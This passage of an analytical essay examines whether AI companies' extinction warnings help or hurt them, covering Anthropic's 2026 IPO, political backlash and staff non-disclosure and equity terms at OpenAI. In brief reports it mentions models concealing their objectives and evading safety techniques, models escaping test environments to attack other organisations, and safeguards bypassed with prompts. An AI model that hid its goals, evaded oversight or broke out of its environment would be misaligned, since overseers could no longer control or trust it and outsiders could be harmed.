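This history shows that companies did not make up the danger to raise money, though they may still profit from repeating it. Altman's record shows why sincerity and profit are separate questions. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI company to promote then, which suggests he believed it. He later led one that raised well over $100 billion. An honest belief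 can be good for business, and investors' behaviour is better evidence of whether these warnings are than any guess about sincerity.

Some executives also behave as if warnings hurt their business. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, and that they were lost and divided over how to give a more hopeful message. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters had found that only 26 per cent viewed AI positively. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives saw the warnings as sincere. If warnings were simply good marketing, executives would be less worried about the fear they cause. One possible explanation is that the same warning appeals to investors, who hear that AI will replace a lot of labour, and alarms voters, who hear that it will replace their own.

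### What investors said after Anthropic's staff warned of extinction

This view was tested in September 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic's IPO, when insiders at the company said publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. Jacob Coxon resigned the same month. One safety researcher said Anthropic believed AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, a statement that The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described as "potentially complicating" the IPO.

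Peck (2026) interviewed investors and analysts that week for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, and they were mostly calm. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when she asked whether they cared about an AI apocalypse. He said that whether a company might end civilisation "isn't necessarily a question that comes up in our meetings". Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

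Singh went further and argued that the danger could increase sales. In his account, if models are powerful enough to threaten people's existence, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, even if they could once have put off that spending. He also thought the publicity was useful: "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." A roadshow is a series of meetings where a company presents itself to investors before it sells its shares.

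Others disagreed. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that investors were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, shrinking existing shareholders' portion. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had estimated the odds that AI could endanger humanity. But he worried far more about "operational or security failures with real financial consequences" than about extinction. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update in 2024 wiped out a good part of its market value.

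Only Singh's comments support the claim that warnings attract money, and he qualified them with "if anything". Sarma described indifference, which would mean that a warning neither loses nor attracts much money. The sample is only four people, two of whom analyse companies for a living and may buy no shares. They were also answering a question about extinction, and Malek, who brought up product failures unprompted, took those much more seriously.

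The fund managers who wished Amodei would stop scaring everyone are further evidence that investors are divided. They wouldn't want fewer warnings from him if they thought the warnings were good for his company.

### How the Anthropic IPO went

Two months later, on 18 November 2026, Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 a share. Its initial range was $70 to $78, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so investor demand was stronger than the company and its banks had expected.

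Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026) lists 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold about 956.4 million of them. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million and kept the proceeds, about $2.0 billion. The banks also had an option to buy 147 million more shares from the company, and Anthropic announced on 20 November that they had used all of it. This raised the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. News reports therefore give two different sizes for the IPO, which was the largest on record by either count. Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from it before fees, in addition to roughly $26 billion from the private sale to chipmakers and cloud companies.

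Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the price reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, CBS News reported. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). They closed at $81.91 on 24 November, after a low of $75.61, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). They recovered just as quickly, closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a machine-written summary that credits CNBC for the figure.

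| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the IPO price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, IPO price | $83.00 | |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | up 34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | up 17% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | down 1% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | up 28% |

On 3 December the shares rose another 8.3 per cent to a record close, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).

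The warnings didn't stop the sale. Anthropic's prospectus included existential risk in 93 pages of risk factors, a section Huamani called unusually long. In a speech at the opening bell on the first day, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing its systems to be confident that they were safe, so investors who bought shares that morning knew he might delay the company's products.

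### Why a successful sale does not show that warnings cost nothing

Nobody can measure what the warnings cost Anthropic, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the company if it had said nothing about danger. At the IPO price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so if the warnings took 5 per cent off its value, the loss would be around $75 billion, as much as SpaceX raised in June. Neither a loss nor a gain of 5 per cent would be visible in the results, because the share price often moved by more than that in a day.

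The 17 per cent first-day rise doesn't show how the September warnings affected demand either. It is measured from the price that Anthropic and its banks set the day before, when investors already knew about the warnings. If the warnings had put buyers off, the banks would have set a lower price, and the shares could still have risen 17 per cent.

Investors had many other reasons to buy. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. It was also the first developer of the most capable models that the public could invest in directly. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX told Reuters that some of the demand might come from investors who did not want to miss a rare opportunity. Index funds have to buy whatever shares are on a published list, regardless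 of what anyone says about extinction. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that these funds could buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

The same difficulty applies to the falls in the share price. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) pointed to a wider sell-off in technology shares. One fund manager said the IPO, like most, had probably been overpriced. An analyst worried that data-centre construction might slow. Bill Gunderson of GCG Advisory Partners, one of the doubters Reuters quoted, said Anthropic had "to get to profitability soon". These were ordinary financial worries, consistent with what Sarma and Singh had said in September.

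Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei proposed federal oversight of AI, including limits on how quickly companies may develop the most capable models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) linked the two events in its headline, but the proposal may not have caused the rise. MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was adding Anthropic to them at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares had also risen by more than 10 per cent in the previous session. At most, this episode shows that a proposal to slow down AI did not cause an obvious collapse in the share price.

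Huamani reported that Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion before the IPO to $22.7 billion on the first afternoon. Amodei and the other founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. The share price is consistent both with the sceptical view that he profited from a company whose fame rests partly on fear and with the defence that he risked billions by continuing to talk about catastrophe when investors had asked him not to.

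### The political cost

Investors are only one audience for these warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that by October 2026 many officials in Washington were tired of hearing AI executives talk about catastrophe. Even officials and lawmakers who favoured AI wished the executives would stop talking and build their products safely. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, objected instead that chief executives like Altman were asking the world to accept some bad results for the sake of the technology, and said that nobody could trust billionaires to decide what was safe.

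Curi's sources were also angry about Anthropic's silence over safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei did not disclose the incidents when he attended a gathering with President Trump in late September. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one unnamed official said. Anthropic said that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. In the same month, officials complained both that the company talked too much about possible disasters and that it said too little about actual incidents. A company that responded to the first complaint by saying less in general would make the second worse.

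The financial cost of this irritation is hard to estimate. The Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Curi did not report that their warnings had prompted it. Sacks, who in 2025 had accused Anthropic of using fear cleverly, complained in March 2026 that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Whether or not his earlier accusation was fair, he was now describing fear as a liability.

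Anthropic suffered a more definite harm when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's November 2026 note *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals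 court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings on the designations could in principle be correct. The California court found that the government punished a company for what it said. The appeals court treated the case as a dispute over control of a supplier, in which the speech was incidental. The quarrel was also about conditions of use, so it is only indirect evidence of how a company is harmed by issuing a warning. Still, a company that says its technology is too dangerous for some uses will eventually have to refuse a customer who wants them, as this company refused the United States government.

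### A worked example with invented numbers

A warning could raise or lower a company's value. In a simple model, the change is the gain from seeming powerful minus the expected costs of regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. Each expected cost is the increase in the chance of that outcome multiplied by the loss if it happens.

Suppose an imaginary company is worth $500 billion, and its chief executive says in a speech that AI could be catastrophic. Investors decide that AI will be a bigger business than they had thought, which adds $10 billion to the company's value. The speech also raises the chance of a strict licensing law by 2 percentage points, and that law would cost the company $150 billion. The chance that nervous customers worth $100 billion will leave rises by 1 percentage point. The speech gives nobody grounds to sue, because the chief executive doesn't say that any product is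 defective.

Now suppose the researcher from the earlier example announces that the company's next model failed her test and that users can trick it into helping with a cyberattack. Investors learn that the model is capable, but they had already assumed that. The possible losses are limited to this product, so each is smaller than the loss from the licensing law would be, but the announcement makes them much more likely.

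| | "AI could be catastrophic" | "Our product failed this test" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from seeming powerful | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Regulation | 2% × $150 billion = $3 billion | 10% × $40 billion = $4 billion |
| Lawsuits | none | 5% × $60 billion = $3 billion |
| Lost customers | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion | 10% × $50 billion = $5 billion |
| Change in the company's value | up $6 billion | down $11 billion |

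A speech warning about AI in general brings a company money, but disclosing that its own model failed a safety test doesn't. One reason is that the speech applies to every AI company, so worried customers have no safer one to switch to, while the failed test sends them to a competitor. The speech is also about a distant danger, and a court or regulator can do more with the result of a test run on a known date than with a prediction.

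The first result depends on the assumption that the speech raises the chance of the licensing law by only 2 points. If it raised the chance by 6 points, regulation would cost $9 billion and the gain would disappear. With any larger increase, the chief executive's speeches would lose the company money too. Kedrosky's worried investors feared roughly this outcome, and the mood Curi described in Washington makes it more plausible than in 2023.

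Suppose also that, in this example, releasing the model with weak safeguards carries a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would cost the company $200 billion, and that repairing them costs $2 billion. The researcher's discovery is then worth $18 billion to the company if it acts on it. That value is the same whether she tells her manager or the newspapers, but telling the newspapers would cost the company up to $11 billion more. A sensible company would therefore want her to find the flaw and report it privately. A less sensible company might also skip the repair, as might one about to sell shares, since its new shareholders would bear much of the loss from a later attack.

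The difference between the speech and the failed test largely reconciles the two views. Malek's answer to Axios drew a similar contrast between extinction and a CrowdStrike-style failure. The Figure AI lawsuit also fits, if Gruendel's allegations are true. He says the company wanted investors to see a safety plan but did not want safety measures that made its robot less impressive.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the example. The investors who complained about Amodei objected to general talk, which should have pleased them. The dispute over OpenAI's economic research concerned harm to the whole economy, and no product had failed a test. In both cases the general warning may have looked expensive because it gave politicians a reason to act, which would put it on the wrong side of the 6-point line. Who gives the warning also seems to matter. When Amodei says that AI could be catastrophic,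 he can add that Anthropic is working to prevent it. When one of his researchers says that the company believes AI could kill everyone within a decade, the warning is almost as general, but listeners may ask why the company is still building it.

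## The view that companies may rightly control what staff say

A company can have good reasons to object to what an employee wants to publish, even when it isn't hiding a danger. Employees may have access to other people's private data and to methods that criminals could use, and they usually agreed to keep this information confidential when they were hired. Defenders of company control add that one person can't always tell which details are harmful, and that a leak can't be undone. These reasons justify some limits on speech, but they don't justify forbidding employees to say anything about risk.

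### Trade secrets, security, attack methods and customers' data

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. At an AI company this can include training methods, the choice of data and plans for new products. A competitor that learned a training method from a researcher's blog would benefit from expensive experiments without paying for them. Companies also have a legal reason to be strict, because one that lets staff talk freely about its methods may lose the right to sue someone who steals them. A company can therefore forbid staff to describe those methods in public, although the law protects some confidential reports that contain trade secrets. Trade secrecy is no reason to ban staff from saying that the company tests its models too little, because a competitor gains nothing from hearing that opinion.

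Rules on what staff may say should be stricter for security. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights. A thief who copied the file could run the model without the company's monitoring and remove its safeguards. Staff should not tell the public where the weights are kept, who can reach them or which defences are weak. But the board and regulators may need to know about the weak defences to get them fixed.

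Safety research produces methods of attack. The researcher in the earlier example got past the safeguards with prompts that a criminal could reuse, so a company can reasonably keep those prompts secret. It has a weaker case for hiding that the safeguards failed, because knowing this gives an attacker some encouragement but doesn't show them how to get past the safeguards.

Staff who investigate misuse may also read customers' conversations, which can contain medical details or business plans. Protecting customers' privacy means publishing nothing that could identify them, but it still allows general descriptions of the misuse. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on people using Claude for fraud, surveillance and cyber operations.

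### The risk of being taken for the company's voice

When an employee of a famous company says something alarming, the press tends to attach the company's name to it. The Information's headline about the "Terminator-style" warning in September 2026 identified the speaker only as "an Anthropic researcher". Customers, regulators and investors may mistake one person's view for company policy, even if that person is junior or works on something unrelated. Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

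A company can therefore decide who speaks on its behalf and ask everyone else to say that their views are their own. The right to choose who speaks for it can't justify banning opinions that carry this disclaimer. The disclaimer works less well for senior staff, since few listeners would treat a warning from the head of safety as a private opinion. But they would take the warning seriously because the head of safety is likely to know about the risks, which is also why the public has an interest in hearing it.

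### The quiet period around a share offering

Companies may never legally mislead investors, and US law further limits what they may say around a share offering, during what is often called the quiet period. The law doesn't define the term, according to the guide *Quiet Period* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The period lasts at least from the filing of the registration statement until SEC staff declare the statement effective. Restrictions on selling begin earlier. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, lawyers widely consider the period before filing to start when the company decides to go ahead with an initial public offering (IPO).

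The law restricts "offers" to sell a company's shares, and the limits change as the sale approaches. Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October.

| Stage | Anthropic's dates in 2026 | Offers the law allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the public filing | Until 26 October | None, spoken or written, except to gauge interest among large investors |
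| From the filing until the SEC declares it effective | 26 October to about 18 November | Spoken offers, and written offers through a prospectus |
| After the SEC declares it effective | From about 18 November | Sales, and other written offers if the buyer also gets the final prospectus |

The prospectus must include a price range before the company can use it to make written offers, according to Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process* (2025). Anthropic left the range blank in its October filing and added it later.

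When the SEC (2005) revised these rules, it said they were meant to make the prospectus investors' main source of information about the sale. Investors can then judge the shares from a document that lawyers have checked and for which the company is liable. For the same reason, the restrictions apply even to accurate statements. A breach, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", can make the company liable for remarks that nobody checked, and the SEC can delay the sale with a "cooling-off" period, according to the law blog Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). Buyers may also be able to demand their money back.

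Whether these limits cover an employee's opinion about AI risk depends on what counts as an offer and who is making it. The SEC and the courts read "offer" broadly, to include statements that might generate public interest in the company or its shares. Gibson Dunn warns that even talk about an industry's growth may count. An engineer who posts that her company's next model will replace half of all programmers is taking a risk, because she is making the shares sound attractive. A post saying that AI might kill everyone seems less like an offer, but a cautious lawyer could still worry about it, since at least one analyst, Mandeep Singh, thought such talk was good publicity for an IPO.

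The restrictions apply to the company and others taking part in the sale. Rule 169, one of the SEC's exemptions, treats a statement as the company's if the company or its representative "authorizes or approves" it beforehand, according to *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. An engineer who posts her own view without asking anyone falls outside that definition. But in 2005 the SEC declined to say that companies are responsible only for authorised speakers, and left the question to general legal principles. A personal opinion about the dangers of AI is unlikely to break the rules if it doesn't mention the shares or the company's prospects, though no rule guarantees this.

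That uncertainty gives companies a reason to go further than the law requires. Ropes & Gray advises that directors, significant investors, management and "other employees" all follow the restrictions. A lawyer whose job is to protect the sale will tell everyone to say nothing, because a delay could be very costly for a company trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, and a researcher's post about extinction brings it little obvious benefit.

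Rule 169 makes it harder to use the quiet period as a reason for stopping routine safety reports. It allows a company that isn't yet public to keep releasing factual information about its business and products if it has released that kind of information before. The timing, manner and form must be consistent with past practice, and the information must be meant for people such as customers, not investors. A developer that has always published test results with each new model can therefore continue. One that starts a new series of reports just before its IPO can't rely on the exemption, although the SEC says that falling outside the exemption doesn't by itself make the reports an offer.

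Anthropic's leaders did not treat the period as a ban on talking about catastrophe. In September 2026, between the draft and the public filing, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was preparing an IPO and winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, who works on making AI systems act as their developers intend, shared the essay on X. He added that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", as Mills reported. The IPO went ahead in November. An employer that tells staff the law forbids opinions like Hubinger's is probably describing its own policy, not a legal rule.

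### Chris Lehane's argument about consequences

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI and threatened murder, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026). Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, then told the San Francisco Standard that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the ideas people were putting out "do have consequences."

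Lehane criticised both people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes and those he called "doomers". He said the extreme predictions had not come true, and that the industry should explain better how AI would benefit people. He was talking about the industry's public language and did not propose a rule for staff, but an employer could easily base one on his argument.

The argument has some force, because an insider's warning carries unusual authority and a few of the people it frightens may be violent. Employees therefore have good reason to say how uncertain their predictions are and to avoid language that makes colleagues sound like murderers. But this doesn't justify withholding a true warning. If the researcher stays quiet about weak safeguards, people may be harmed by a cyberattack that the warning might have helped prevent.

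The argument can also be extended to ordinary criticism. Hours after the attack, Altman suggested on his blog that an investigative article had led to it. The article described him as "unconstrained by truth", a complaint about his honesty that has little to do with warnings that AI could end the world. Mother Jones (2026) called the connection unsubstantiated. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reports that Altman also accepted that criticism of AI was valid, given the stakes, and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

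San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, made a similar complaint about "incendiary rhetoric". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which quoted her, noted that Altman was among the industry leaders who had said AI could bring mass unemployment or mass destruction. Gizmodo replied to Lehane that executives had used these warnings to sell their products and were now telling everyone else to calm down. If alarming words do cause violence, executives bear more responsibility than researchers, because they have larger audiences. Lehane himself still wanted risk to be discussed, and in September he called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

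### Why executives softened their predictions about jobs

Some executives changed their own message in the following weeks. In May 2025 Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said AI would fully automate the tasks of workers such as lawyers and accountants within 12 to 18 months. But according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". In June Suleyman said he had meant that AI would help people complete their tasks, not replace them. Mousicos reports that Amodei also retreated, but doesn't quote him doing so.

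One explanation is that the evidence changed. In a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 chief executives and other managers, published in February 2026, about two-thirds used AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect on their operations. US employers added 178,000 jobs in March. This explanation fits Altman's statement well, since he compared what he had expected with what had happened. It fits Suleyman's less well, because only four of his 12 to 18 months had passed and nobody could yet know whether he was wrong.

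The other explanation is public relations. In the NBC News poll that found so few voters positive about AI, 46 per cent viewed it negatively, and the attack on Altman's home had made that hostility frightening. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. But Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in the same fortnight in June as they filed for IPOs. A company that only wanted to calm the public before an IPO would have avoided that subject as well. The executives may have worried about the subject of jobs in particular, since more voters expect to lose a job than to die in an AI catastrophe. The public record doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

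Either way, the episode shows that well-informed people make bad forecasts about AI, so a company can fairly ask its staff to give their reasons and admit their doubts. It is a poor argument for banning alarming forecasts, because a ban would have silenced the executives first. Altman's prediction was public, so he could correct it openly.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the researcher's test result is true and embarrassing, but contains no attack instructions once she has removed her prompts. The company still has a serious argument for keeping it private. If staff may publish every failure, the company that tests most thoroughly will look the most dangerous, customers will go to a competitor that never ran the tests, and managers will order fewer tests. This justifies delaying publication while the company checks the result and repairs the safeguards. It is no longer a good argument once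 the company sells the model while making safety claims that the result contradicts, because customers are then relying on claims the company knows are false.

A company can admit a weakness without revealing technical methods. Nolan reports that Anthropic said in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". Investors learn a good deal from this disclosure, which contains almost nothing useful to competitors or attackers.

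An employee's personal estimate of the risk of catastrophe is easier to defend. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate above 10 per cent within ten years, according to Trent. Hubinger's estimate contains no trade secret, attack method or customer data. It also did not contradict the company. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that such concerns exist "within our organization". A company can reasonably ask only that the speaker label the estimate as personal, unless the estimate reveals something confidential. For example, an employee who says her estimate doubled after last Tuesday's training run reveals to competitors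 that the run produced something remarkable.

Companies have the strongest case for silence when they have not yet fixed a security flaw, because attackers can use a public announcement before customers can protect themselves. Security researchers usually report such a flaw privately, give the company a deadline, often 90 days, and publish afterwards. The deadline matters because attackers may find the flaw on their own, and a company under no pressure may leave it unfixed.

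OpenAI's experience shows what can go wrong when a company doesn't act on a private report. Two employees emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate, months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times report. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI also dismissed flaws that independent researchers reported, at least at first. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports. The employees had good reason not to publish the technical details. But once the executives had refused to act, confidentiality no longer served to give the company time to fix the problem, and the employees had a strong case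 for going to a regulator or saying publicly, in general terms, that the tests were not secure.

### Who decides what counts as a secret

Critics reply that companies seldom draw such careful distinctions. A non-disclosure agreement or staff policy may forbid revealing "confidential information" without defining it, which lets managers decide afterwards that an embarrassing risk was confidential. Employees who can't tell what the rule covers will also keep quiet about things it allows. Outsiders can't easily check the company's decision. Without seeing the information that OpenAI's three dismissed employees allegedly mishandled, the public can't judge whether it was dangerous or merely awkward.

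The best argument for company control is that someone has to decide before publication what can be released, and an employee often can't judge this well alone. She may not know that a harmless-looking detail completes a method another team has kept secret. Publishing an attack can't be undone, whereas a company can later lift a restriction it imposed by mistake. The technology also changes too quickly for a company to list every dangerous detail in advance. Joshua Achiam's complaint about the 2024 letter applies here too, because colleagues may stop sharing their doubts if they expect to read them in a newspaper.

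This argument gives companies good reason to review what staff publish, but little reason to leave the review to managers whom the information would embarrass. A company could state in writing that opinions and public facts are never confidential. It could also require reviewers to explain what harm publication would cause whenever they refuse it, set them a deadline, and let the employee appeal to someone outside the product and communications teams. Google's review of sensitive topics involved the public relations team, whose members have no special knowledge of which findings would help an attacker.

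## How contracts and equity keep staff quiet

A review like Google's restrains only current staff, but a contract can bind a researcher after she leaves, when the company can no longer dismiss her. Equity makes former staff take such contracts seriously. A researcher might ignore a threat to sue, because suing a safety researcher brings a company bad publicity, but she is less likely to risk losing millions of dollars in shares she has already earned.

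### What staff sign, and when

| Term | What it does | When staff usually accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-disclosure | Bars them from revealing confidential information | On joining, sometimes again on leaving |
| Non-disparagement | Bars them from criticising the company, even with public facts | On leaving, often in return for severance pay |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Bars them from telling anyone that they signed it | On leaving |
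| Forced arbitration | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | On joining |
| Cancellation or buy-back of equity | Lets the company take shares back | On receiving the equity, often through company documents they never see |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Lets the company stop them selling shares while it is private | On receiving the equity, in the same way |

Non-disclosure agreements are the most common of these terms and the easiest to defend. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the LessWrong forum in May 2024, one commenter had signed OpenAI's agreement about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He thought this was reasonable because he could still discuss anything he had learned elsewhere. Another commenter replied that people who can't work out what their agreement covers tend to say almost nothing about the company.

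Companies usually pay for a promise not to criticise them. US law often doesn't require severance pay, so an employer can offer a departing employee several months' salary in return for one. If she refuses, she loses only money the company didn't already owe her. But if the agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell a contented former employee from one who has promised to keep quiet, and colleagues can't compare terms before they sign.

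Arbitration keeps disputes out of public view, though it doesn't forbid anyone to speak. The allegations against Figure AI and xAI became public because Gruendel and Kim filed them in open court. An arbitrator would normally have heard them in private.

The last two terms in the table depend on how vesting works. The technology writer Patrick McKenzie, in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, describes a common schedule in which an employee earns none of her shares until her first anniversary, then a quarter at once and the rest monthly over three years. The company can usually buy back shares that haven't vested. Once shares vest, people in the industry treat them much like salary already paid. An employee who is dismissed in her eleventh month loses the whole year's equity, even if her contract has no clause about criticism.

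### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his first public explanation was "I resigned." Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left the same week with a polite message, and other former staff said little. Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, which barred them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

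This was much harsher than paying for silence with severance. According to documents in a follow-up Vox article of 22 May, OpenAI offered nothing for the strictest agreement except equity the employee had already earned. Piper told McKenzie that many of these people would have turned down severance, because they could easily find another job, but felt differently about losing millions of dollars they regarded as theirs. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual."

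OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. In two cases Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One former employee asked for another week, and a second asked for two. A company representative told the second that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book". A separate letter gave staff 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, the form of equity OpenAI then used.

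Most former employees signed. One refused and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed its threat. In new papers, it told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it organised while it was private. He would still own his units but might be unable to sell them for years. OpenAI could make this threat and still truthfully say that it had not taken anyone's equity.

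Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the company's equity, former employees lost their units if they didn't sign a release within 60 days. The documents also let the company reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who took part in tender offers. An employee could therefore obey every term of her exit agreement and still worry that the company would find another way to punish her.

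Daniel Kokotajlo, later a signatory of the 2024 letter, refused to sign. He wrote in the discussion started by simeon_c that the equity he gave up would probably have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth had he kept it. The New York Times later valued it at about $1.7 million. He didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and media attention scared him a little, but he wanted to keep the right to criticise the company. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

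Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity to leave without signing. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Both accounts can be true, because he resigned in April and the 60-day deadline for signing had not passed when her first article appeared. He left expecting to lose the equity, and OpenAI had not yet had to decide whether to cancel it. OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but most people who faced it still signed.

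### What OpenAI's executives knew, and what they changed

Sam Altman responded on X on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and would not do so from people who refused to sign. He accepted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he was embarrassed by it: "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

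The documents make these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter that included the 60-day condition. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, since executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

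Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them, according to Fortune (2025). Markov made the declaration in support of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he had joined Anthropic, a competitor. His claim is sworn testimony, but no court has ruled on whether it is true.

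By 22 May, after Altman's apology, OpenAI had said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the company had promised not to criticise the employee in return. Those mutual agreements are more likely to be individually negotiated settlements. OpenAI did not rule out excluding critics from tender offers. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

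The secrecy clause had worked well until then. Piper had heard rumours of the agreement years earlier but could not prove them. She told McKenzie that the breakthrough came when departing staff refused to discuss the terms by telephone and insisted on email. Their messages left a written record that OpenAI could not easily dispute. Within a week of her first article, the company had abandoned terms it had used for about five years.

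### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 anonymous whistleblowers filed complaints with the SEC, the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's staff agreements, and on 1 July they wrote to the SEC's chairman asking for an investigation. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any reward the government might pay them for reporting. It was unclear whether these terms were still in force.

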